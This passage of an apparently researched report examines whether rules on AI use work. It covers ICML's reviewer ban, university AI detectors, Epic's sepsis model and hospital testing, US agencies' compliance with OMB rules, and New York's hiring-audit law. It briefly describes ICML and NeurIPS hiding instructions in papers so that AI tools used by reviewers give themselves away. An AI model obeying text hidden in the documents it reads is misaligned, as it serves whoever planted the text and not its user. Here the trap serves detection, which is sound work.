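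ICML therefore both detected violations and penalized them, which hardly any of the frameworks described so far had done. The evidence was also unusually strong. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review among all those under the ban.

The rejections don't show that the penalty deterred anyone. ICML also banned language models in 2025, but the organisers gave no figure from that year for comparison. The penalties came after the flagged reviewers had submitted their reviews, so any deterrent effect would appear only at later conferences.

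### Did the ban itself change anything?

ICML also ran an experiment with the comparison group that the journal study lacked. Among reviewers who would accept either rule and whose assigned papers all allowed AI, the organisers randomly placed 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive rule. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text.

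| | Ban | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that the detector classed as human-written | 48.2% | 35.4% |

The difference of about 13 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance, and because the groups were assigned at random, the rule is the likely cause. This is some of the best evidence that a written rule on AI can change what people do.

The detector also found signs of AI in about half of the reviews written under the ban. Some of these may be false alarms, but reviewers' own accounts point to many breaches. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Under the permissive rule, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it forbade. Only about 7% of reviewers answered, and Kim and colleagues excluded those whom ICML had already caught, so the true figures could be higher.

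The hidden phrases, by contrast, appeared in only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban. They can reveal that a reviewer uploaded the paper to an AI tool and pasted in its answer, but not that a reviewer typed in notes and asked the tool for a better paragraph.

The experiment compared a ban with a looser rule, so it doesn't show how either compares with no rule. Everyone under the ban also faced a possible penalty, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of the threatened penalty. The reviewers had no strong preference between the two rules, and people who dislike a ban might obey it less.

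The ban changed how reviewers worked, but it made no visible difference to which papers were accepted. In a parallel experiment, Kim and colleagues took the papers whose authors allowed AI and randomly assigned a tenth of them to reviewers under the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Average scores were also almost identical, though reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer.

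### Objections to the trap

The organisers admit that the trap is easy to avoid, and information about it was public for almost the whole review period. They may therefore have punished careless reviewers while missing those who hid what they were doing.

Some researchers object to the deception. NeurIPS, another large conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for it, wrote that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Auer at first rejected one paper because he found the hidden text and assumed the authors had planted it to win a good review. He changed his mind only when he saw the same thing in a second paper. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who notice the text not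 to penalise the paper.

Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot. That is plausible, but Shah is defending his own scheme. Another objection is that papers usually have several authors, so when ICML rejected a paper because of one author's review, the co-authors also lost their place at the conference, even if they knew nothing about it.

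One clear advantage of deception over ordinary detectors is that it produces very few false accusations. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on about 50,000 reviews, in which the detectors often mistook human-written reviews polished by AI for AI-written ones. Even a low error rate would lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference.

### Rules that did less

Two other cases suggest that ICML's result was not typical. In late 2023, the AACR banned its peer reviewers from using generative AI. Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that the number of reviewer comments flagged by a detector fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter after the ban, then started rising again. They call this a drop of more than 50%, but by their figures it is 26%. With numbers this small, some or all of the drop could be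 chance.

NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. In 2026 it required authors to write these papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and to attest that they had done so. NeurIPS then ran the submissions through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text in 42.7% of the papers, up from 11.9% in 2025, before the rule.

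The rule probably didn't cause the rise, because AI text also increased in the conference's datasets track, from 0.8% to 9.3%. But a signed promise did not keep AI-written papers out. The organisers ran a stricter version of the check and rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions. For 123 more, they required a version history to prove that people had done the substantive work.

### Students

Universities that ask students to declare AI use have had similar trouble. King's Business School in London made a declaration compulsory for coursework. In *Addressing student non-compliance in AI use declarations* (2024), Chahna Gonsalves reported that up to 74% of students did not comply. Students feared that declaring AI use would count against them, found the guidelines ambiguous and saw teachers enforce them inconsistently. Researchers give much the same reasons for not declaring AI use in their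 papers.

Clearer rules may not be enough to change what students do. The *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found that 80% of undergraduates said their university's AI policy was clear and 76% thought their university would spot AI in their assessed work. Yet the share who had used generative AI for assessments rose from 53% to 88% in a year. Much of that use was probably within the rules, since many universities let students ask AI to explain an idea, so the rise in use, as with the journals, doesn't necessarily mean a rise in breaches.

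There is some evidence that course rules matter. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes surveyed students at a selective American college and found that more than 80% used AI for academic work. They concluded that an institution's policies can influence how students use AI, but some groups comply more than others. A ban could put the students who obey it at a disadvantage. However, the survey relies on students' own reports, and students may overstate how much a rule would sway them. An experiment like ICML's, which randomly assigned different rules to sections of the same course, would be more convincing.

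### What universities did with detectors

Many universities began using software to find breaches of their AI rules. In April 2023 Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker was already widely used, added a detector for AI-generated text. Universities have since taken different approaches to detection.

The California State University system kept Turnitin's AI detector. The news outlet CalMatters reported in 2025 that the university was paying Turnitin more than $1.1 million that year, including about $163,000 extra for AI detection. The purchase shows that the university wanted to catch students who broke its rules, but not that students changed how they used AI.

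Australian Catholic University relied too heavily on Turnitin's AI detector. Turnitin warns that its AI score should not be the only basis for action against a student. Australia's ABC News reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Some students had to hand over notes and search histories to clear their names, and the university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. It said it had dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence, but students could still wait months for a decision. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

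Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, within months of its launch. Turnitin claimed the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written papers. Vanderbilt had put 75,000 papers through Turnitin's software in 2022, so it calculated that about 750 of them could have led to false accusations. It also objected that Turnitin had not explained how the detector worked.

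A university can't easily copy ICML's trap. Some teachers hide instructions in their essay questions, but a student who retypes the question, or reads the answer before handing it in, will usually avoid being caught.

### Specific, visible, enforced

The cases differ in whether the rule is specific, whether anyone can see a breach, and whether anything follows.

| Rule | Is it specific? | Can anyone see a breach? | Does anything follow? | What happened |
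|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals' disclosure policies | Often not; "light editing" may be exempt | Rarely | Seldom | Disclosure reached 0.43% of papers |
| AACR's ban for reviewers | Yes | Partly, with a detector | None reported | A small dip, then a rise |
| King's declaration for students | Students found it ambiguous | Rarely | Inconsistently | Up to 74% did not comply |
| NeurIPS position papers | Mostly | Partly, with a detector | Rejection | AI text rose; NeurIPS rejected 178 papers |
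| ICML's ban for reviewers | Yes | Partly, with hidden phrases | Deleted reviews and rejected papers | About 13 points more human-written reviews than under the looser rule |

ICML's ban did best on all three and has the clearest evidence of an effect, but it is the only rule in the table that anyone tested with a randomised experiment. Some of the other rules may have had effects that nobody could measure.

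The NeurIPS case suggests that the three features aren't enough by themselves. Its rule was fairly clear, and the organisers had a detector and had warned that they might reject papers, but many authors ignored the rule anyway. One difference is consent. People submitting position papers to NeurIPS had to accept its rule or submit elsewhere, while ICML's reviewers had a choice of rules, and those under the ban had chosen it or said they could accept it. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) says the organisers expected this to make enforcement less adversarial.

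Some institutions have responded with rules about things they can check. ICLR, another machine learning conference, uses detectors only to decide which papers deserve a closer look, and said it would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist. The preprint server arXiv now bans authors for a year for invented references or other obvious signs of unchecked AI text, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). An editor can look up a reference in a minute without a detector. Such rules do nothing about careful, undisclosed use of AI, but they address some of the harm that careless use does to readers.

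The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* is one of the two journals in He and Bu's study that allow AI without requiring disclosure. Its editors explained that they had no consistent way to check.

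## Do hospitals test the AI they buy?

Hospitals can check an AI system more easily than journals can check an author, because their records show what later happened to each patient. A hospital can run a model on last year's admissions and count how often it was right. This is a form of local evaluation, or testing a model on the deployer's own data and users, before or after it goes live. Nearly all the health frameworks described earlier call for some kind of validation or evaluation.

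### The sepsis alarm at Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better when staff treat it early. Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic health records in the United States, offers hospitals a model that gives each patient a sepsis score and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021. Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation.

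The University of Michigan's health system had a licence for Epic's sepsis model. It had set up a committee to oversee its use of machine learning, chaired by Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher. Singh became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how well their tools worked. Epic told customers that the sepsis model was highly accurate, but nobody had checked this independently. Singh and colleagues compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

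They measured the model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

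Singh attributed the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had noticed, at the time they noticed it. An alarm that sounds while the doctor is already ordering antibiotics could count as a success under that definition, but it gives the doctor no new information. Michigan used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said the two sides disagreed about the definition, and that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

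With the alarm set to sound at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 sepsis cases.

- Sepsis cases flagged: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843
- Share of all sepsis cases flagged: 843 / 2,552 = 33%
- Share of flagged patients who had sepsis: 843 / 6,971 = 12%

Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Reassessing patients at every high score to find sepsis occurring within the next four hours would have taken 109 assessments per case. The alarm did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

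Epic disputed the study's conclusions. It said that Michigan had set the threshold low, which produces more false alarms, and cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. The complaint about the threshold is only partly convincing, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but increased the share of cases missed, which was already two-thirds. The AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold.

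Michigan's result also fits a wider pattern. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled tests by outside researchers of five Epic models, which predict such things as sepsis, readmission and missed appointments. The models were less accurate in these tests than Epic had reported, and their accuracy varied widely.

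### How the second version has done

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in November 2022. Hospitals can train this version on their own patients' records (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. It did better than the first version at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

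To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the alarm would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

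The third column strongly supports local evaluation. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, its alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and nobody would have known without checking Michigan's own records.

False alarms remain common because most patients don't have sepsis. Among 1,000 patients like those counted at Michigan, about 41 would develop it, and the alarm would catch 25 of them. It would also sound for 163 of the other 959 patients, or about 17%. Of the 188 flagged patients, 25, or 13%, would have sepsis. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops within 12 hours.

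The study may overstate the model's performance. Staff at all four sites were already seeing its alerts, which could have prompted some of the tests and antibiotic orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis. All four sites had also tuned the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how well it works without that tuning. The study was not designed to test whether the alerts save lives.

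Michigan did not abandon the first version after its poor result in 2021. All four health systems were using that version to alert staff before they changed to the second, and Michigan's results for the second begin in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published the poor result. Keeping a weak alarm can be reasonable if it occasionally catches a patient whom staff have missed. But on the four levels set out at the start, Michigan's test changed what staff knew, and for years it did not lead the hospital to replace the system. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version for live predictions, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

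### What hospitals report

National figures on testing come from a survey by the American Hospital Association (AHA), the main trade body for US hospitals. The AHA asks hospitals what share of their predictive models, which estimate a risk or classify a patient, have been evaluated on data from the hospital or its health system. The US health department's technology policy office published the results for 2023 and 2024 as percentages of hospitals that use predictive AI (ASTP, 2025).

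| Type of evaluation | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 80% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 73% | 74% |
| Monitoring after the model goes live | Not asked | 58% | Not asked | 79% |

The share of these hospitals that test for accuracy is 82% if it includes those that have tested only some or a few of their models, and 71% if it doesn't. A hospital that has tested two of its 20 models counts towards the 82%, although most of the AI its patients encounter is untested.

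The share of hospitals that tested any of their models barely changed between the two years, but the share that tested most of them rose considerably, especially for bias. The improvement seems to have come mainly from hospitals that already did some testing and began to do it more consistently.

#### Why published figures differ

Other researchers have calculated different percentages from the same survey. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of hospitals testing for accuracy at 70.7% in 2024, almost the same as the government's figure. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) puts it at 65.6%. That paper counts 1,752 hospitals as users of predictive models, including some whose models were not built into the record system,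 whereas the government's figure is based on 1,587.

The share of hospitals that test their AI depends on whether hospitals without AI are counted. About 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their record system in 2024, and 71% of those tested all or most of their models for accuracy, which is about half of all hospitals (0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50). *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites one study finding that 47.4% of hospitals did no accuracy assessment and another finding that 70.7% of adopting hospitals did one. These findings would be compatible if the first study included hospitals with no AI to assess.

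The results also depend on how "don't know" answers are counted. In 2024, 15% of hospitals using predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had tested it for accuracy. Another 82% had tested at least a few models, so only about 3% said they had tested none. But Everson and colleagues found that 32.6% of hospitals did not test for accuracy, test for bias or monitor results for most of their models. A journalist could use the same survey to report either that hardly any hospitals neglect testing or that a third do no consistent testing.

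#### What a "yes" means

Hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, who may have reason to present the hospital well. AHA (2025), the questionnaire for the following year, gives examples of what counts as evaluation, such as measuring a model's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches). It has no questions about how many patients the test covered, what it found or whether the hospital acted on the result. A hospital that repeated the Michigan study could therefore give the same answer as one that checked 50 records with the vendor's help.

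Of the hospitals surveyed, 58% responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The researchers weighted the answers to represent hospitals of different sizes and types, but weighting can't correct for any hospitals that didn't respond because they had no testing to report. Part of the rise between the two years may also have come from a change in which hospitals responded.

The share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year, according to Huang and colleagues, which casts some doubt on the hospitals' other answers. A hospital that doesn't know who developed a model will have trouble finding out how the developer defined sepsis.

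### Generative AI spread before the evidence on testing

Most of this evidence is about predictive models, but many hospitals have since bought generative AI, which produces text. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, with 77% using generative AI and 69% using predictive AI. The most common application was ambient documentation (73%), which records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note.

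In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had used generative AI tools built into their record system. That share roughly doubled to 61% in 2025. Everson and colleagues had expected about half of hospitals to be using these tools by the end of 2025.

Hospitals can check a sepsis alarm against whether patients developed sepsis. A conversation can have many acceptable notes, so to test a note-taking tool, somebody has to compare the draft with the recording and look for errors, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned or a drug allergy left out. In 2025 the AHA added a survey question asking what share of generative tools each hospital had evaluated on its own data for accuracy, including "usefulness of generated text", and for bias. Richwine and colleagues used that year's survey but reported only on adoption, so their paper doesn't show whether testing kept up.

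A smaller survey by UPMC Enterprises (2026), part of a large health system in Pennsylvania, suggested that 92% of health systems evaluate AI from outside companies before deploying it, and that clinical documentation was the most common use. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey: Health System AI Validation Methods Vary Widely* notes that the survey covered 25 executives, so 92% is 23 people. Some described formal test cases that managers had to sign off on, and others described a limited pilot. A pilot in which 20 doctors say they like the tool is useful, but it may not reveal how often the notes are wrong.

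Published results for these tools can have the same weakness. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the Permanente Medical Group, a large American doctors' group, reported that its AI note-takers saved 15,791 hours of documentation time and that 84% of physicians saw a positive effect on communication. Neither figure measures whether the notes were accurate.

Hospitals that tested their predictive AI most thoroughly were slower to start using generative AI than some that tested less. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals by how many of three practices (accuracy testing, bias testing and monitoring) they applied to most of their predictive models in 2024. Of the hospitals that did all three, 40% already used generative AI and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that did only one, 61% already used it and 18% planned to. The most thorough hospitals may have waited so they could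 prepare, but for-profit hospitals could also explain some of the delay, since about half of them planned to start within the year. Hospitals that did none of the three were the least likely to have plans for generative AI, so hospitals that skipped testing were not generally rushing to adopt it.

### Who tests, and who supplies the models

The hospitals most likely to report testing are medium-sized or large, in cities, and part of a multi-hospital system. Those using the leading record system are also more likely to test, according to ASTP. These are mostly the same hospitals that use AI. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in a system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones.

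In the 2023 survey, better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test for accuracy and bias than hospitals using models from outside developers (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Paige Nong, who led the study, warned that rural and other hospitals with few resources buy products "off the shelf" that may have been designed for very different patients. If she is right, these hospitals have the most reason to test their models, even though they are the least able to do so.

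Where a hospital gets a model affects whom it can ask for help. The table shows the sources hospitals used in 2025, as a percentage of the hospitals using each type of AI. Many used more than one source.

| Source | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Record-system vendor | 74% | 61% |
| Another company | 68% | 85% |
| The hospital itself | 55% | 29% |

Richwine and colleagues think that "self-developed" usually means a commercial model that the hospital has modified, for example by writing its instructions, rather than one it trained from scratch. Hospitals are also turning to companies other than their record-system vendor for generative AI, which gives them more choice but also more suppliers to question. Among hospitals with a chatbot for patients, 83% got it only from sources other than that vendor.

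Hospitals usually divide responsibility for testing AI. In 2024, 74% said more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Two-thirds had a committee or task force for these evaluations. ASTP compares this to banking, where users, risk managers and internal auditors each check a financial model, but the comparison holds only if each group in a hospital has a different job.

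### Did frameworks cause the rise?

The Joint Commission issued its guidance in September 2025, so it can't explain the rise in testing between 2023 and 2024. Other frameworks existed earlier and may have helped, but the survey has no question on whether a hospital follows one. ASTP says it will be critical to understand how different frameworks contribute to evaluation, which suggests that nobody has measured this yet.

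Money helps explain which hospitals test their AI, but it does less to explain why testing became more consistent within a single year, unless hospitals suddenly had more to spend. According to TechTarget, Everson and colleagues thought that a hospital's record-system vendor and its resources to buy tools might drive adoption more than its capacity to evaluate them. A hospital can therefore afford AI without having anyone who can test it.

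Expertise is a more convincing explanation of the differences between hospitals. Michigan's study needed people who could extract thousands of records, choose a definition of sepsis and argue with the vendor about it. Hospitals that build models already employ such people. But large hospital systems tend to have the money, the experts, the leading record system and the committee together, so it is hard to separate the effects of each with a survey.

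Vendors may also have made testing easier. A hospital that trains Epic's second sepsis model on its own records has already gathered much of the data it needs for a test. New federal rules requiring disclosure of how models work may have given hospitals better information to start from. A useful study would offer a random half of small hospitals a testing kit and some help from a data scientist, give the rest only a framework, and count how many models each group had tested a year later.

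### What happens inside a hospital

Case studies show more clearly than the survey what a framework requires of people. One Canadian hospital system used several AI tools but had no single arrangement for governing them. Interviews with staff showed that only some teams checked whether a tool was feasible and consulted clinicians. Monitoring was often missing, and nobody provided ethical oversight of the AI used in clinical practice.

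The hospital system held workshops, adopted formal policies and set up a committee that included clinicians, technical staff, ethicists, researchers and patients. It also planned a central list of AI tools, a modest but necessary step because a hospital has to know which tools it has before it can test them. The committee began to try out and revise the policies using real tools. However, the participants decided that the committee should oversee AI while department heads chose which tools to adopt. The committee would probably fail the earlier test of whether anyone can use a framework to refuse a tool, although a department head might pass.

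Another university hospital asked project partners to critique its AI framework and the accompanying checklist. *Expert Evaluation of an AI Governance and Ethics Framework* (Apfelbacher, Christoforaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners found the approach promising but thought some parts were unclear or difficult to fit into daily work. The hospital plans to revise the framework. The study evaluated whether people could accept and use the document, and did not examine whether any AI tool had changed as a result.

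UC Davis Health in California examined a model it had built to predict which patients would need emergency care or an unplanned hospital stay in the next year, so that staff could offer them extra support. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team applied the hospital's own nine-step fairness framework to the model, using data on 114,311 patients. Relative to actual outcomes, the model predicted lower risk for Black, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and multiracial patients than for white patients. Staff considered only patients above a certain risk score, so some who needed help could have been missed.

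The framework also changed how staff worked with the model. Some patients had told the team that competing demands made it hard to answer the phone, so staff began calling at different times. The team made clinicians, not the model, responsible for the final decision on whom to enrol. But the team met regularly for two years to develop and apply the framework, and UC Davis had built the model and could redesign it. A small hospital that buys its model would have neither advantage.

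The First Hospital of Hebei Medical University in China temporarily suspended one of the three services on its AI platform until it had settled who had the authority to approve updates. The services questioned patients before a consultation, helped cancer specialists discuss cases, and monitored drug treatment. Tian, Zhao and colleagues describe the suspension in *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, which traces 18 months of the hospital's work on the platform through 17 sets of internal documents and other records.

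Several of the researchers work at the hospital, and some had helped document the project, so they had good access but were not outsiders. The suspension is still better evidence than a policy document, because the hospital gave up a working service, at least for a while, over a question of governance rather than a failed accuracy test. It had not yet decided who could approve updates to the model, and an update can leave a hospital using a version that has not been tested.

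## Do binding rules change more than voluntary frameworks?

The hospital in Hebei suspended its service voluntarily, but governments sometimes order institutions to test their AI, publish information about it or stop using it. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for deployers are too new to judge, but several other rules have been in force long enough for auditors, researchers and journalists to check whether institutions followed them.

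### The April 2026 deadline for US agencies

The most demanding of these rules is M-25-21, the memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), to give the memorandum its title, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. By April 3, 2026, agencies had to document seven practices for each high-impact system:

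- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and the person accepting the risk signs
- monitoring after the system goes live
- training for the staff who operate it
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- a human review and a chance to appeal for the people affected, where appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

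Agencies buy much of their AI, and the memorandum accounts for this. An agency that can't see the vendor's code, model or data must test the system from outside, for example by sending it questions and studying the answers.

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks these safeguards, unless it has a waiver or the system is a pilot of limited scale and duration. But OMB set no specific penalty for an agency that ignores the rule. It also stated that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person treated unfairly by a system can't sue under the memorandum.

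#### Who complied?

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 in agencies' annual AI inventories for 2025. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* found an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445, though that total includes systems not yet deployed. A blank entry doesn't prove that a safeguard was missing. Agencies began publishing these inventories in January 2026, before the deadline, so the figures mostly show how much work remained.

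There seems to be no government-wide count of what happened next. The best substitute is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which draws on questions to 28 agencies and on their updated inventories. The table adds later reports on two departments that missed the deadline.

| Agency | High-impact AI around or after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Described safeguards for all 90 deployed systems; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
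| Labor | Reported one system, with every safeguard in place; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Reported one system, with monitoring unfinished and no independent review |
| State | Retired one system; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from one system; had not met all requirements for its one deployed system |
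| Energy | Removed the label from both of its deployed systems |
| Homeland Security | Published its update in July, about three months late |
| Justice | Had published no update by August |

Veterans Affairs accounts for most of the visible compliance. Its 90 systems include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and the deadline at least got the department to publish information about how it manages them. But the department wrote this information itself, and a completed form can't show whether a test was any good.

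The Justice Department was further from compliance. According to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026), the FBI's nine deployed high-impact systems had met none of the requirements as of January. In August, the FBI's chief AI officer said it had 139 approved uses of AI, compared with 50 in its public inventory. The FBI said the rest would appear in the next annual inventory.

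#### Ways around the rule

Hardly any agency used a waiver. FedScoop found one in use at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that the Energy Department didn't class as high-impact. An agency that grants a waiver has to report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, so deciding that a system isn't high-impact is usually less trouble.

Agencies had made that decision for 110 systems in the 2025 inventories, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many reasoned that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The previous administration's rule was much broader because it also covered systems that "significantly influence" an outcome. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on that administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that when AI informs a human decision, it can be very hard to tell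 whether it is the principal basis. She thought it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all.

Some downgrades are reasonable. The Energy Department's two systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that probably doesn't decide anyone's rights. Others are harder to defend. Brookings found that 32 systems in the riskier category in 2024 lost that status in 2025, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement, while another 175 kept it.

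The Department of Homeland Security used several of these exits at once, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled its licence plate reader as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained that when the department decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner." But the department also moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact and described its safeguards.

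Agencies did stop using some systems. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely people awaiting immigration decisions were to abscond. It also retired a tool that screened job applicants' CVs, and the Coast Guard retired one for spotting people in distress in the water. Including the systems at Veterans Affairs and the State Department, agencies retired or pulled back eight high-impact systems, plus an unknown number at Labor and NASA. Homeland Security gave no reasons in its inventory, so it may have retired some of these tools simply because they worked badly or cost too much.

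#### What the auditors found

Inspectors general, government auditors who work independently of agency managers, have begun to check agencies' AI paperwork. Managers at the IRS, the tax agency, said they had checked the quality of the data behind their high-impact AI, but the inspector general found testing documents for only one of five cases, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). The agency agreed to complete its impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

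The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact AI, but its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying any, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency's inventory also omitted a pilot with the data company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, and managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

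### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 binds private employers but has a narrower aim. It covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, and they must publish the results and notify applicants. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation.

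The audits centre on a figure called the impact ratio. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 / 40 = 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

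These numbers don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, which means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule people's conclusions. An employer whose recruiters glance at the score and then read the CV can conclude that it has nothing to publish, without having to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

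Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a worse result would have had good reason to decide that the law didn't apply, since publishing the figure could invite a discrimination lawsuit. The published audits may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is.

City officials depended heavily on complaints, though they could have resolved some of this uncertainty by asking employers what software they used. In December 2025, auditors for the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

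According to the Comptroller's summary, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had trouble spotting violations when employers had disclosed nothing. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they are unlikely to complain. Even those who suspected it and called the city's hotline might not have got through. When auditors made test calls, staff failed to route about three-quarters of them to the right department.

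The city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If it starts inspecting employers without waiting for complaints, repeating the students' search would be a simple way to see whether the inspections make a difference.

### Britain's register of algorithms

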